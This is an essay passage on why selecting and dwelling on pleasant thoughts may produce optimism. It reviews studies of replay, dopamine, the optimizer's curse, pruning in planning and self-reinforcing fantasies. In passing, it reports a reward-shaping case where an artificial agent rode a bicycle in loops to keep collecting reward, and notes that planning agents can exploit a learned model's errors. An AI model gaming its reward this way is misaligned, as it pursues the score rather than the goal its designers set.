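Gain is the extra reward the animal can expect at a place because the replay changes what the animal does there. Need is how often the animal expects to visit that place, with sooner visits counting more.

Suppose a commuter has just heard that the bridge she crosses five days a week is closed. A tunnel would save her 20 minutes a trip. If we count saved minutes as reward, thinking through the route has a gain of 20 and a need of 5, so it is worth 20 × 5 = 100. She has also booked a beach holiday, but thinking about the beach again won't change anything she does, so its gain is 0 and it is worth 0. Mattar and Daw's theory therefore predicts that she will think about the route, while Byrnes's keep-or-drop rule seems to predict that she will think about the beach.

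Byrnes could answer that the thought of dodging a traffic jam is appealing too. Often it will be, and then the two theories agree. Their predictions differ when a thought is useful but unpleasant, or pleasant but useless. An experimenter could teach people about a prize that is already theirs and a loss they can still prevent, then see which one they think about in idle moments. Byrnes's theory suggests they would favour the prize, while Mattar and Daw's suggests the loss. If the experimenter then makes the loss unavoidable, Mattar and Daw's theory implies that people should stop thinking about it, because doing so no longer brings any gain. Both theories have trouble explaining the mother waiting up for her son, because by midnight her thoughts may be useless as well as horrible.

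An experiment on rats provides something like the case of a useful but unpleasant thought. In *Hippocampal Awake Replay in Fear Memory Retrieval* (2017), Chun-Ting Wu, Daniel Haggerty and colleagues gave rats mild shocks in one zone of a track. When returned to the track, the rats avoided the zone, but their hippocampal neurons replayed the path leading into it. We would expect this if the brain replays what is useful, but not if it replays what is pleasant, unless fear holds the rat's attention in the way Byrnes thinks anxiety holds a parent's.

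More recent evidence partly supports both sides. *Hippocampal representations of alternative possibilities are flexibly generated to meet cognitive demands* (Comrie, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) reports on rats foraging among patches whose chances of reward kept changing. The hippocampus represented alternative paths in proportion to their current relative value, and these representations predicted where the rats went next, as one would expect if better prospects get more thought. However, distant patches appeared mostly when the rats were updating their estimates of value, which fits the view that the brain thinks about whatever it currently needs to work out. Daw co-wrote the paper, and its title favors the explanation based on usefulness. Thinking about the better patch is also useful to a rat choosing between patches, so the proportionality to value does little to distinguish the two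 explanations.

### Raising dopamine

If dopamine carries or trains the signal Byrnes describes, changing dopamine should change what people think. Researchers usually do this with L-DOPA, a Parkinson's drug that the brain converts into dopamine. In *Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans*, Sharot, Shiner and colleagues (2009) gave L-DOPA to people who then imagined good things happening to them. Afterwards, they expected more pleasure from those events. The proposal predicts this result if dopamine raises the value of whatever a person has in mind. But the study measured expected enjoyment, which Byrnes distinguishes from valence.

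Sharot, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2012) studied beliefs about personal risk in *How Dopamine Enhances an Optimism Bias in Humans*. Twenty-one volunteers took L-DOPA in one session and a placebo in another, a week apart. In each session they estimated their chances of suffering 40 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate they saw the average risk for people like them, and later they estimated all 40 again. An average car theft risk of 25% is good news to someone who estimated 40%, but bad news to someone who estimated 10%.

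L-DOPA made no significant difference to how much people changed their estimates after good news. After bad news, they changed their estimates less on L-DOPA than on placebo, a pattern seen in 76% of them. Forgetting doesn't explain this, since their memory for the figures was, if anything, slightly better on the drug. A second group took citalopram, which acts on serotonin, and showed no such change.

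The result fits the general idea that the brain's reward machinery biases belief, but it fits Byrnes's particular explanation less well. He holds that reward affects beliefs by steering what people look at, and in this experiment everyone saw every figure, welcome or not. He could say that people on L-DOPA spent less time thinking through the unwelcome figures, but the experiment did not measure that. Sharot and colleagues suggest instead that L-DOPA interferes with the dips in dopamine that help people learn from bad outcomes. If dips in a reward signal help set someone's estimate of her risk of robbery, then reward is training a belief about the facts, which is closer to Scott Alexander's explanation than to Byrnes's.

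*A Pessimistic View of Optimistic Belief Updating* (2016), by Punit Shah, Adam Harris, Ulrike Hahn and others, also criticised the task itself, arguing that the asymmetry in how people update their beliefs after good and bad news is a statistical artefact. Shah, the lead author, had taken the L-DOPA finding as evidence in his first response, *Toward a Neurobiology of Unrealistic Optimism* (2012), and discussed its implications.

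Part of the argument is that the task can misclassify good news as bad. Suppose a woman who keeps her car in a locked garage thinks the average risk of theft is 40% and her own is 10%. She then learns that the average is 25%. This counts as bad news on the task because 25% is higher than her estimate of her own risk, but it is good news for her because theft is rarer than she thought. If she keeps her estimate at 10%, she will appear to be resisting bad news. Shah and colleagues showed in simulations that perfectly rational agents could appear optimistic on the task. In five experiments, analysed in several ways, they found no evidence of optimistic updating.

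In *Optimistic Update Bias Holds Firm* (2017), Neil Garrett and Tali Sharot reported that the bias survived in their own data under a range of analyses, including ones modelled on their critics'. They also argued that confounds had hidden it in Shah's experiments on positive events. The critics responded with *Optimism Where There Is None* (2022), by Jason Burton and colleagues, who ran three preregistered versions of the task with neutral events and 300 participants in all. People still updated more in one direction than the other. Wishful thinking can't explain this asymmetry when the events are neutral, so the task can produce an apparent bias without it.

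The evidence for the L-DOPA result is stronger than the evidence for the bias in general, because the same people did the same kind of task on both days and an artefact of the task should affect both. The artefact could still have a larger effect on one day if the drug changed people's first estimates or made their answers less consistent. A simpler problem is that every event was a misfortune, so bad news always meant raising a percentage. A drug that made people reluctant to raise numbers would have produced the same result. The study had 21 participants, and a larger replication that includes pleasant events is needed.

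Byrnes's explanation depends more directly on whether people choose to look. *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking* (Vellani, de Vries and colleagues, 2020) tested this with an imaginary stock market and 232 participants, half of them on L-DOPA. The participants invested in two companies and watched the market as a whole rise or fall. On each of 200 trials they could then bid up to 99 pence to see the value of their own portfolio, or to avoid seeing it. They could not change their investments, so knowing the value could not help them.

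People on placebo bid about 1.9 pence more for the information when the market had risen than when it had fallen. As the proposal predicts, they were keener to look when they expected to like what they saw, but the difference is very small on a scale that runs to 99 pence. In both groups, bids depended more on how far the market had moved than on whether it had risen or fallen.

With L-DOPA, the preference for good news shrank to about 0.4 pence, not distinguishable from zero. The drug changed how people treated losses rather than making them more curious overall. Bigger expected losses made people significantly keener to look on L-DOPA, but not on placebo.

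Whether this supports Byrnes depends on what dopamine does. If extra dopamine makes appealing thoughts more appealing, L-DOPA should have widened the gap between how much people looked at good news and bad news, but the gap closed. If dips in dopamine make thoughts repellent and L-DOPA fills in those dips, people should mind bad news less and therefore look at it more, as they did. Vellani and colleagues similarly suggest that the drug made people less pessimistic about how bad the news would feel.

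That second reading is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment. People who are more willing to look at bad news should learn more from it, yet Sharot's volunteers learned less from bad news on the same dose of L-DOPA. Both findings could hold if the dips discourage people from looking at bad news and also help them learn from it. L-DOPA would then make people more willing to look but less able to learn. However, this explanation again assumes that a reward signal trains beliefs.

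Evidence from other drug studies is also mixed. According to the review *Active information sampling in health and disease*, drugs that raise or lower dopamine have generally had no significant effect on how much information people gather. The review suggests that dopamine may matter mainly when information is pleasant or unpleasant but has no practical use, as in the stock-market task. Most wishful thinking about pensions or health, however, involves information that people could use. *Dopaminergic modulation of positive expectations for goal-directed action* points in the opposite direction from Sharot's result. Parkinson's patients on higher doses of levodopa, another name for L-DOPA, lacked the exaggerated expectations that healthy people have about their own actions. The patients differed in how far the disease had progressed, and the effect of dopamine may reverse once there is too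 much of it, so this is weak evidence against Byrnes, though it shows how easily one could explain a result in either direction.

L-DOPA is a crude test of Byrnes's hypothesis, because it raises dopamine throughout the brain for an hour or more, while the signal he describes would have to change from one thought to the next. Herd, who reached much the same view as Byrnes after years of research on dopamine and thinking, considers it consistent with a great many findings, but concedes that the evidence does not firmly establish that dopamine signals valence. He says this is partly why he never wrote the idea up properly himself. The other reason he gives is that neuroscience funders don't normally pay for work on hypotheses this broad.

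## Why selecting promising thoughts produces overestimates

If the brain favours thoughts with a high expected value, people will spend a lot of time on appealing plans, but they won't necessarily think too highly of them. Someone whose predictions are too high about as often as they are too low can still be too optimistic about the plans she acts on, because she chooses the ones she rated highest, and she is more likely to have overrated those.

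### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. For example, a family might be choosing between two holiday cottages that they would enjoy equally. Their guess of how good each one would be is off by some random amount. If they book the cottage with the higher guess, they will probably be disappointed, even though their guesses were unbiased.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, the family overrates the chosen cottage by 0.56s on average and underrates the other by the same amount, so the guesses are still unbiased overall. The overestimate grows with the number of equally good cottages, to 0.85s with three, 1.54s with ten and 2.51s with a hundred. If the family scores ten cottages out of 100 and s is 10 points, they will expect about 15 points more than they get, on average, from the one they choose.

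These figures come from the expected value of the highest of n random draws. John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a general formula, which in this case becomes:

average overestimate = s × n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the probability density of one error at x standard deviations, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that the other n − 1 errors are all smaller. The factor n is there because any of the n options could have the largest error.

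The curse is mostly a problem when the options are close in true value. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options. If neighbouring options differ in true value by s, people pick the best one 73% of the time and overrate their choice by 0.54s. (A simulation error had led them to report 0.22s.) If the gap is 3s, people pick the best one 98% of the time and overrate it by only 0.07s.

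In a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that the curse doesn't mean people choose badly. The family loses nothing by booking one of two equally good cottages. The overestimate does harm when they use it for something else, such as deciding whether a holiday is worth the money.

Byrnes's keep-or-drop rule compares each thought with zero instead of picking the best from a list, but it also favours overrated plans. If every candidate plan is really worth 0, only overrated plans score above 0, and they are overrated by about 0.80s on average. If every plan is really worth −s, only about one in six scores above 0, and those plans are overrated by about 1.53s on average. Someone who keeps searching for a way out of a hopeless situation will therefore tend to settle on a plan she badly overrates. Artificial agents that search for plans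 using a learned model can likewise end up exploiting the model's errors.

People can overestimate the options they choose without wishing for anything. A commenter on Gelman's post gave the example of firms bidding for a contract, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it would happen even if every firm used a dispassionate accountant. Evidence that people overrate the plans they choose therefore only weakly supports Byrnes's theory, because almost any theory in which people choose by imperfect estimates predicts the same thing.

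### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have expected of such an option before estimating its value. If the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives:

adjusted value = m + k × (estimate − m), where k = t² ÷ (t² + s²)

Here m is the average value of options of this kind, and t is the standard deviation of their true values. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. Because k is between 0 and 1, it moves each estimate towards the average. The estimate hardly moves if the options' true values differ a lot and the errors are small, but it moves almost all the way to the average if the true values are nearly identical.

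Suppose cottages average 50 points, and t and s are both 10. Then k is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5. Among ten cottages, the highest guess will average about 72. Halving its distance from 50 gives 61, which is also how much the family will enjoy that cottage on average. The original guesses were right on average for cottages of any given quality. But the family knows only their guess, not the cottage's quality, so they need to know how good cottages with a guess of 72 usually turn out to be.

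Shrinkage can also change which option is chosen. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagined ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labelled 50. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by up to 19 coins either way, and the highest is 60. These nine labels average about 49 and vary about as much as they would from the errors alone. Shrinkage therefore pulls the 60 down to about 49, which makes the box labelled 50 the better choice. In the commenter's example, each of the other nine boxes actually holds 45 coins.

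Smith and Winkler call their method "disciplined skepticism". Its weakness is that someone has to supply the prior. A family that has never rented a cottage, for example, may have little idea what m and t are. Yakov Ben-Haim raises this objection in a lecture, *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025), and suggests looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one.

The brain might learn to make the correction without calculating it. If plans that look wonderful keep turning out merely good, reward prediction errors will train the critic to value such plans less. The curse should therefore fade for choices people make often, such as what to have for lunch, but persist for rare decisions, such as starting a business, and for plans that people imagine but never carry out, because they never find out how those would have turned out.

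### When bad outcomes drop out

The optimizer's curse comes from mistakes about how good things are, but dropping unpleasant thoughts can produce optimism even in someone who makes no such mistakes.

Consider a man who may invest in a friend's restaurant. He can imagine it thriving, which would be worth +10 to him, breaking even, which would be worth 0, or going bankrupt, which would be worth −20. All three are equally likely, so the investment is worth (10 + 0 − 20) ÷ 3, or about −3.3, and he should refuse. But suppose that whenever he thinks of bankruptcy, he drops the thought nine times out of ten and imagines another outcome. For every ten times he keeps the thought of success, he also keeps the thought of breaking even ten times and the thought of bankruptcy once. The average of the thoughts he keeps is:

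(10 × 10 + 10 × 0 + 1 × −20) ÷ 21 ≈ +3.8

The investment now looks attractive, although he has valued each outcome correctly. Thinking longer won't help, because he will only become more certain of the wrong average. He could correct the error by counting each remaining thought of bankruptcy ten times, but only if he knew how often he had been dropping it. If he dropped the thought half the time instead of 90% of the time, the investment would seem to break even, and at any rate above half it would seem profitable.

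The example assumes that he judges the investment by averaging the outcomes he imagines. If he knows the odds and uses them, he can push bankruptcy out of his mind and still reach the right answer. The example also assumes that he stops thinking about bankruptcy but keeps thinking about the restaurant. If the thought of bankruptcy made him drop the whole idea, he would be too cautious instead. Byrnes suggests that the brain tries to replace the bad parts of a thought and keep the good ones, which would explain why only the thought of bankruptcy is dropped.

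Whether ignoring a bad possibility causes optimism also depends on whether the thinker controls it. A chess player can safely ignore her own terrible moves because she won't play them, but she will overrate her position if she ignores her opponent's best replies. The restaurant's bankruptcy is like the opponent's reply because the investor can't prevent it by not thinking about it.

### Trains of thought that stop early

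Dayan and Huys (2008), in *Serotonin, Inhibition, and Negative Mood*, built a computer model of a mind that cuts unpleasant trains of thought short. The model has 800 intermediate thoughts and 200 final outcomes. Half the outcomes are good and half are bad. Half the thoughts lead mainly to good outcomes, and the rest lead mainly to bad ones. Each thought has eight possible successors, six on its own side of this divide and two on the other. A train of thought follows these links until it reaches an outcome, and the model learns how good each thought is from where it leads.

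In the model, serotonin can stop a train of thought before it gets that far. A thought with a positive value always continues. If the value is negative, the chance of continuing falls exponentially as the value decreases. In the main simulation, a thought valued at −0.1 continues only about one time in seven, even though outcomes are on average about 0.8 away from zero. When a train stops, another starts from a random thought.

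With this inhibition, the model overestimated the values of bad thoughts because it rarely followed them to the end. It also spent 55% of its time among the thoughts on the good side. When Dayan and Huys removed the inhibition, that share was 50%, and the model learned the values of its thoughts without bias over 20,000 trains of thought.

The model can avoid a thought without an accurate estimate of how bad it is. A few bad endings are enough to push its estimated value slightly below zero, after which most trains of thought stop and learning slows. Similarly, someone might stop thinking about her debts after a few unpleasant minutes, before adding them up, and so not realise how much trouble she is in.

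The model's estimates are optimistic partly because Dayan and Huys gave every thought an initial value of zero. If every thought had started with a very negative value, stopping early could have kept the estimates pessimistic. Similarly, a child who assumes that all dogs bite and therefore avoids them will not discover that most are friendly.

Dayan and Huys also treat thoughts as actions. In their model, inhibition raises the average reward because fewer trains of thought reach bad outcomes. This makes sense if the trains represent an animal's actions, since an animal that stops walking towards a predator avoids getting eaten. But the woman with debts doesn't reduce them by not thinking about them, even though she has a more pleasant evening.

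The model is meant to explain a puzzle about depression. Serotonin seems to be involved in predicting bad events, yet drugs that increase it treat depression, and depleting it can bring symptoms back in people who have recovered. In the model, lowering serotonin after learning lets trains of thought continue to bad outcomes that the mind has learned to underestimate. This produces a series of nasty surprises, but also a more realistic view of the model's world.

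Evidence about serotonin's role is still indirect. *Direct serotonin release in humans shapes aversive learning and inhibition* reports an experiment with a drug that increases serotonin at synapses. When people faced losses, the drug appeared to make them less sensitive to the losses and more inclined to hold back their impulses. The second effect fits Dayan and Huys's model, but it involves holding back actions rather than abandoning thoughts. Byrnes could accept the model without accepting its claims about brain chemistry, since he allows many systems to contribute to valence. In the model, a thought's net value determines whether it continues, which is close to Byrnes's rule.

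### Pruning in a planning game

*Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people prune their plans in this way. Forty-six volunteers learned their way around six boxes on a screen. In each box, they could press one of two keys, each of which took them to a different box and won or lost them money. Most moves won 140p, won 20p or lost 20p, but some brought a large loss of 70p, 100p or 140p, depending on the volunteer's group. Starting from a random box, volunteers had to make between two and eight moves and earn as much as possible. Eight moves allow 2⁸ = 256 routes, too many to check.

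The researchers could not observe people abandoning a line of thought, so they compared mathematical models of the choices people made. A model in which people considered every route to its end predicted 77% of choices. Allowing people to stop partway improved the fit, and adding a separate probability of stopping after a large loss improved it further. The best model, which also included a learned attraction to boxes that had led to rewards before, predicted 91% of choices.

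According to that model, 40 of the 46 volunteers were more likely to stop thinking ahead after a large loss than after other moves (14 of 15 in the 70p group, 12 of 16 in the 100p group and 14 of 15 in the 140p group). This pruning cost the 140p group nothing, because there was always an equally good route without a large loss. It cost the other groups money, the 70p group most of all, but they pruned about as much. Huys and colleagues concluded that pruning is a reflex. Volunteers also gave losses about 1.4 times as much weight as equal gains, but this did not account for the pruning.

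The experiment supports Byrnes's claim that a bad thought can end a line of thinking, but it doesn't show wishful thinking. For example, a route that loses 70p and then wins 140p is worth +70p in total. Someone with, say, an 80% chance of stopping after the loss counts only a fifth of the later gain on average, so she underrates the route, valuing it at −70 + 0.2 × 140 = −42p. Pruning makes people too optimistic only when something worse lies beyond the point where they stop, as when the investor imagines the restaurant closing but not the loan he would still have to repay.

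Later research supports the finding about pruning more than the proposed link with mood. None of the volunteers in the 2012 experiment was clinically depressed, but those with more symptoms of low mood pruned more after large losses. *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* again found pruning after large losses, but no difference between depressed and healthy people. The study included no neurochemical measurements, so it could not test whether serotonin was responsible.

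People might also prune for reasons other than finding a thought unpleasant. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* analyzes the same task using a theory in which planning depends on how useful further information would be. A route that begins with a large loss is often not the best one, so a person with limited time might reasonably look elsewhere. People kept pruning when it cost them money, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but they could have been overusing a shortcut that normally works. Researchers could test the two explanations against each other by making a large loss signal that a big reward comes right after it. If people still stopped at the loss after plenty of practice, a reflex would be the better explanation.

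### Overrated plans and false beliefs

Someone can overrate a plan without believing anything false about the world. If asked how often new restaurants fail, the investor may give the correct figure, which his world-model learned from the news and from restaurants closing on his street. But that figure has little influence on how attractive the investment seems while he is picturing a full dining room.

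One could tell the difference by asking him to bet. If he would accept fair odds on a stranger's restaurant failing but still wants to invest in his friend's, he might be ignoring the figure or he might think his friend is an exception. Asking him for the odds on his friend's restaurant would help to show which. If he gives realistic odds and invests anyway, he has overrated the plan. If he sincerely says that bankruptcy is unlikely, he has a false belief. Dropping unpleasant thoughts could have caused that belief if he judged the odds by how often he had imagined each outcome, but so could reading only about restaurants that succeeded.

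## Whether a pleasant fantasy reinforces itself

The learning theory behind Byrnes's proposal implies that a fantasy that never leads to any reward should lose its appeal with repetition. The investor who keeps picturing his friend's restaurant full of diners presumably enjoys the picture, but this enjoyment shouldn't keep strengthening the habit. If the enjoyment rewarded him for picturing the restaurant, he would do it more often, enjoy it again, and so on. Every pleasant fantasy would then get a little stronger each time, and people would spend more and more of the day on a few favourites.

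### The arithmetic of an empty fantasy

The reward prediction error at each step is:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward received at that step, V(now) is the value the critic gives the current thought, and V(next) is the value it gives the next one. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. The critic then adjusts V(now) by the error multiplied by a fraction called the learning rate.

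Suppose a woman on a bus switches between an ordinary thought, such as which stop comes next, and a fantasy about being offered a wonderful job. The ordinary thought has a value of 0 and stays there, because she has had it in so many other circumstances. The critic values the fantasy at 10. She receives no reward at any point, and the discount is 0.9. The errors are:

entering the fantasy: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = +9

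leaving the fantasy: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10

She leaves one step after she enters, so the second error counts 0.9 times as much as the first. The discounted total is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so the lift on entering and the drop on leaving cancel exactly. Each extra step in the fantasy produces an error of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the discounted total is still 0 however long she stays.

The drop also lowers the critic's estimate of the fantasy's value. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate falls from 10 to 9 after the first visit, to 8.1 after the second, and to about 1.2 after the twentieth.

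The fantasy's value falls this quickly partly because the example holds the ordinary thought's value at 0. If the critic can revise that value too, the ordinary thought gains value because it leads to the fantasy. After twenty round trips, the ordinary thought's value has risen to about 4.2 and the fantasy's has fallen only to about 4.3. Both then decline by roughly 1% per trip. A fantasy could therefore make situations that prompt it, such as sitting on the bus, attractive for quite a while before both lose their appeal.

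### The shaping theorem

Computer scientists met a version of this problem in reward shaping, the practice of giving artificial agents extra rewards to speed up their learning. In one case, researchers rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward again on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this. Their answer uses a "potential", written Φ, which can assign any number to each state the agent might be in. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* give the permitted extra reward as:

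F = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

Adding this reward never changes which behaviour is best. With a suitable potential, a cyclist who gains reward by approaching the goal loses it by riding away, so riding in circles earns no net reward.

The formula is the prediction error without the reward and with the potential in place of the value. If the woman's brain treated the lift on entering her fantasy as a real reward and the drop as a real penalty, she would gain nothing overall by going round the loop. Ng and colleagues also proved that adding any other kind of reward, apart from rescaling the original one, may lead to worse behaviour unless more is known about the task. A fantasy could reinforce itself if the lift counted for more than the drop, because the woman, like the cyclist, would then gain by going round the loop.

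The theorem is about the best behaviour, which an agent settles on only after it has learned enough, so the agent may behave differently for a long time before then. An agent that receives extra rewards of the permitted kind makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential built into its values. Valuing a fantasy at 10 is therefore like starting with too high an estimate, and the fantasy can attract a lot of attention before experience corrects that estimate.

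### What could keep a fantasy going

Byrnes can explain today's daydream without reinforcement. In the *Introduction* to his series, he separates what valence makes the brain do now from how it changes the brain for later, and says he is mainly interested in the first. Under the keep-or-drop rule, the woman keeps thinking about the job offer because its value to her is currently 10, and the small negative errors reduce that value by only 1% each moment. At that rate, the fantasy would take 69 moments to lose half its value. Byrnes's theory does not specify how long a moment is, but the fantasy could easily outlast the bus journey.

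If she still has the same fantasy next year, however, something must have kept its value up. Perhaps the images trigger innate reward, since imagined feelings can contribute to real ones. If the fantasy brought a real reward of 1 per moment, the error while she stayed in it would be 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. The critic would then leave the value at 10, which would be accurate for as long as she stayed. Sexual fantasies are the most plausible case, because the body obviously responds to them. It is less clear what innate circuit would respond to a job offer.

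This explanation works only if the brain keeps reward separate from predictions of reward. Valence combines the two, so it matters which part trains the critic. If all of the valence counted as reward, a fantasy valued at 10 would produce a reward of 10. Leaving the fantasy would then produce an error of 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, so it would never fade. Staying would produce an error of +9, so its value would grow without limit. People tire of their daydreams, which suggests that the learned part of valence does not count as reward, or at least not fully.

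Real events could also restore a fantasy's value. A woman who dreams of job offers sometimes receives praise at work, and the critic may treat the two as similar. Suppose one in five updates to the fantasy's value comes from a real success worth 10, and the other four from daydreams that lead nowhere. The value will then hover around 2. If so, people should keep fantasising longest about things they sometimes get. Even people who never win the lottery may keep fantasising about it, because the fantasy includes houses, holidays and grateful relatives, which they may have enjoyed in real life.

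A fantasy can also be worth having because it interrupts something worse. Suppose the woman dreads her present job, and every ordinary moment on the bus has a reward of −0.5. The value of her ordinary thoughts settles at −5, because −0.5 + 0.9 × −5 = −5. A moment spent in a fantasy that brings no pleasure but suspends the dread is worth 0 + 0.9 × −5 = −4.5. The difference of 0.5 is the dread she has been spared, and it gives her a reason to return to the fantasy even if she no longer enjoys it. Dollard and Miller's account of repression relied on the same kind of relief.

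Finally, the brain might give credit for entering a fantasy without giving blame for leaving it. This could happen if, as Byrnes suggests, credit and blame go mainly to whatever became active just beforehand. If the woman's daydream ends because the driver brakes hard, the jolt is the most recent thing to become active, so the critic might blame the jolt and leave the job offer's value at 10. Misplaced blame can keep a fantasy's value from falling, but the value would rise only if the fantasy brought some reward or led to an even better thought.

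### Learning from imagined encounters

Several experiments show that imagining something pleasant can change what people like. In *Forming attitudes via neural activity supporting affective episodic simulations*, Benoit, Paulus and Schacter (2019) asked 18 people to name places they felt neutral about and people they strongly liked or disliked. The participants then repeatedly imagined meeting one of these people at one of the places. Afterwards they liked the places better, especially those where they had imagined meeting someone they liked. A preregistered replication with 30 people again found a difference between places paired with liked people and those paired with disliked people.

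A later study, *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error* (Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues, 2025), examined how this learning happens. Each of the 49 participants named acquaintances they felt neutral about. On each of 96 trials, the participant lay in a brain scanner and chose between two of these acquaintances. A sentence then described a scene with the chosen person, such as receiving birthday wishes from them or getting a borrowed bicycle back broken. The participant imagined the scene for eight seconds and rated how pleasant it was. Two of the acquaintances appeared in pleasant scenes 80% of the time, and two others 30% of the time.

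Participants came to choose the first pair more often, and liked them better afterwards, although nobody had met anyone or received anything. The researchers compared several models of the choices. A simple learning rule gave the best account of 32 of the 49 participants:

new value = old value + learning rate × (pleasantness − old value)

The term in brackets is a prediction error that treats the pleasantness of the imagined scene as the reward. Activity in the ventral striatum, which also responds to prediction errors about real rewards, rose and fell with this error.

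This is good evidence that imagery can supply the reward that the job-offer fantasy lacked. But the rule does not make a fantasy grow without limit. For example, a pleasant scene might count as 1 and any other scene as 0. If 80% of the imagined scenes with an acquaintance are pleasant, the acquaintance's value rises from 0.5 to about 0.8 and stays near there, because by then the scenes are on average as pleasant as expected.

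The experiment also differs from a daydream in that a computer picked each scene, so the participants did not know which one was coming. Dabas and colleagues call the error "endogenous", meaning that it arises within the mind. There is some evidence for this, because activity in the striatum fitted the whole eight seconds of imagining better than it fitted a brief response to the sentence. Still, much of the surprise came from the sentence. Someone who chooses what to daydream about knows that the job offer is coming, so imagining it may teach her much less.

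Another difficulty is that participants rated scenes, and a person can rate a scene as pleasant without feeling much pleasure. Some of the ratings may have measured how good participants thought a real birthday greeting would feel. The brain activity makes it less likely that this is the whole explanation.

In both experiments, imagining may have done more to raise value than to lower it. The learning rule predicts that the value of acquaintances imagined mostly in neutral or unpleasant scenes would drop from 0.5 towards 0.3, but people liked them as much as before. In the 2019 scanner experiment, people even came to like the places where they had imagined meeting someone they disliked. Dabas and colleagues suggest that repeatedly imagining anything makes it a little more likeable, which might have offset the effect of the unpleasant scenes. They also point out that those scenes were milder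 and that people imagined them less vividly. Whatever the reason, the result resembles credit without blame. An experiment with thoroughly unpleasant scenes would test whether imagining can also lower value.

### Raising one's own dopamine

A fantasy might also reinforce itself by releasing dopamine. Foo, Lozada and colleagues (2021) found in *Reinforcement learning links spontaneous cortical dopamine impulses to reward* that mice can learn to raise their own dopamine. They implanted sensor cells in the cortex of mice and saw dopamine there rise briefly about once every 140 seconds, with no obvious cause. They then gave nine mice a drop of sugar water whenever their dopamine passed a threshold, and raised the threshold after each success. The mice received no other signal. By the second day, their dopamine climbed steadily during the session, and the bursts began about 5 seconds before the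 mice licked for sugar, compared with about 11 seconds after licking before training.

When the researchers stopped giving sugar, the increase disappeared within a day. It came back in the three mice that started receiving sugar again. If raising dopamine had been its own reward, the mice should have carried on without the sugar. The result shows that an animal can control its dopamine, but counts against the idea that it will do so for its own sake. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the sensors were in a part of the cortex that deals with touch. Foo and colleagues say the spontaneous bursts there do not appear to signal reward prediction errors, so a mouse might have little reason to want more of them.

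Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, engineered mice so that laser light would activate their dopamine neurons, then let them switch on the laser by pressing a lever. The mice quickly learned to press it. Animals working for food slow down as they get full, but these mice did not. In the arithmetic, the laser acts like a +9 that the brain can neither cancel by predicting it nor offset with a −10. The mice's persistence is what the shaping theorem would lead us to expect from this asymmetry. A fantasy would need a similar way around the brain's predictions to be as compelling.

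There may be a weaker version of this in ordinary behaviour. *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* reports on mice that were exploring freely, without any reward. Using dopamine measurements from real mice, the researchers trained a simulated agent to choose movements that would bring it as much dopamine as possible. The agent reproduced the choices the mice made. Chance fluctuations in dopamine may therefore strengthen whatever the animal happens to be doing. If the same is true of thoughts, some fantasies could become habits partly by luck. However, the researchers assumed that dopamine was rewarding, and their model predicted movements, not thoughts.

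The ventral tegmental area (VTA) is a small region of the midbrain that contains many dopamine neurons. In *Cognitive Neurostimulation* (2016), MacInnes, Dickerson and colleagues asked volunteers to motivate themselves by thought alone while a scanner measured their VTA activity. Before training, the volunteers' efforts did not reliably increase it. Some of them then practised while watching a display of their own VTA activity, a technique called neurofeedback. Afterwards, they could raise the activity without the display, and they did better than the comparison groups.

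The result from before the training is more relevant, because daydreamers get no feedback from a scanner. If appealing thoughts reliably activated the brain's reward system, the volunteers should have been able to activate it from the start. An earlier experiment, *Neurofeedback-mediated self-regulation of the dopaminergic midbrain*, did find something like this. At first, its participants raised their midbrain activity without any feedback when they imagined rewarding scenes.

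Neurofeedback training doesn't always have a lasting effect. Hellrung, Kirschner and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation*, combined data from two experiments with 59 participants in all. On average, people who had received accurate feedback were no better at raising midbrain activity afterwards than people whose feedback had been inverted. Individuals differed a great deal, and those who improved most during training with accurate feedback also tended to do best afterwards. Perhaps some people can reward themselves by thought much more easily than others, which would help to explain why a few people daydream so much more than the rest.

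Nature Asia's *Brain training may help boost the immune system* (2026) describes a trial with 85 participants that tested whether training the reward system affects the response to a vaccine. Participants chose their own mental strategies, and VTA activity was higher with strategies that involved positive expectation. But EMJ's *Brains Reward Circuitry Boosts Immune Function* reports that activity in the reward system also increased in the group trained on other regions. Succeeding at the task may have been rewarding in itself, whatever people were thinking about.

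None of these studies shows that raised midbrain activity makes people return to the thought that raised it. When the experiment by MacInnes and colleagues came out, Duke Today (2016) reported that the team had not yet tested whether the training changed behaviour. A direct test would be to let people think about whatever they liked after training and check whether they returned to the thoughts that had raised midbrain activity most in the scanner.

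### Ainslie on why daydreams wear out

In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who studies impulsive choice, accepts that people can reward themselves by imagining things and asks why anyone bothers with the real world. He argues that a reward available at any time soon loses its appeal. Much of the pleasure of a story depends on an appetite, such as suspense or longing, that takes time to build. A daydreamer can skip to the best part whenever she likes, and usually does, which uses up the appetite before it has grown.

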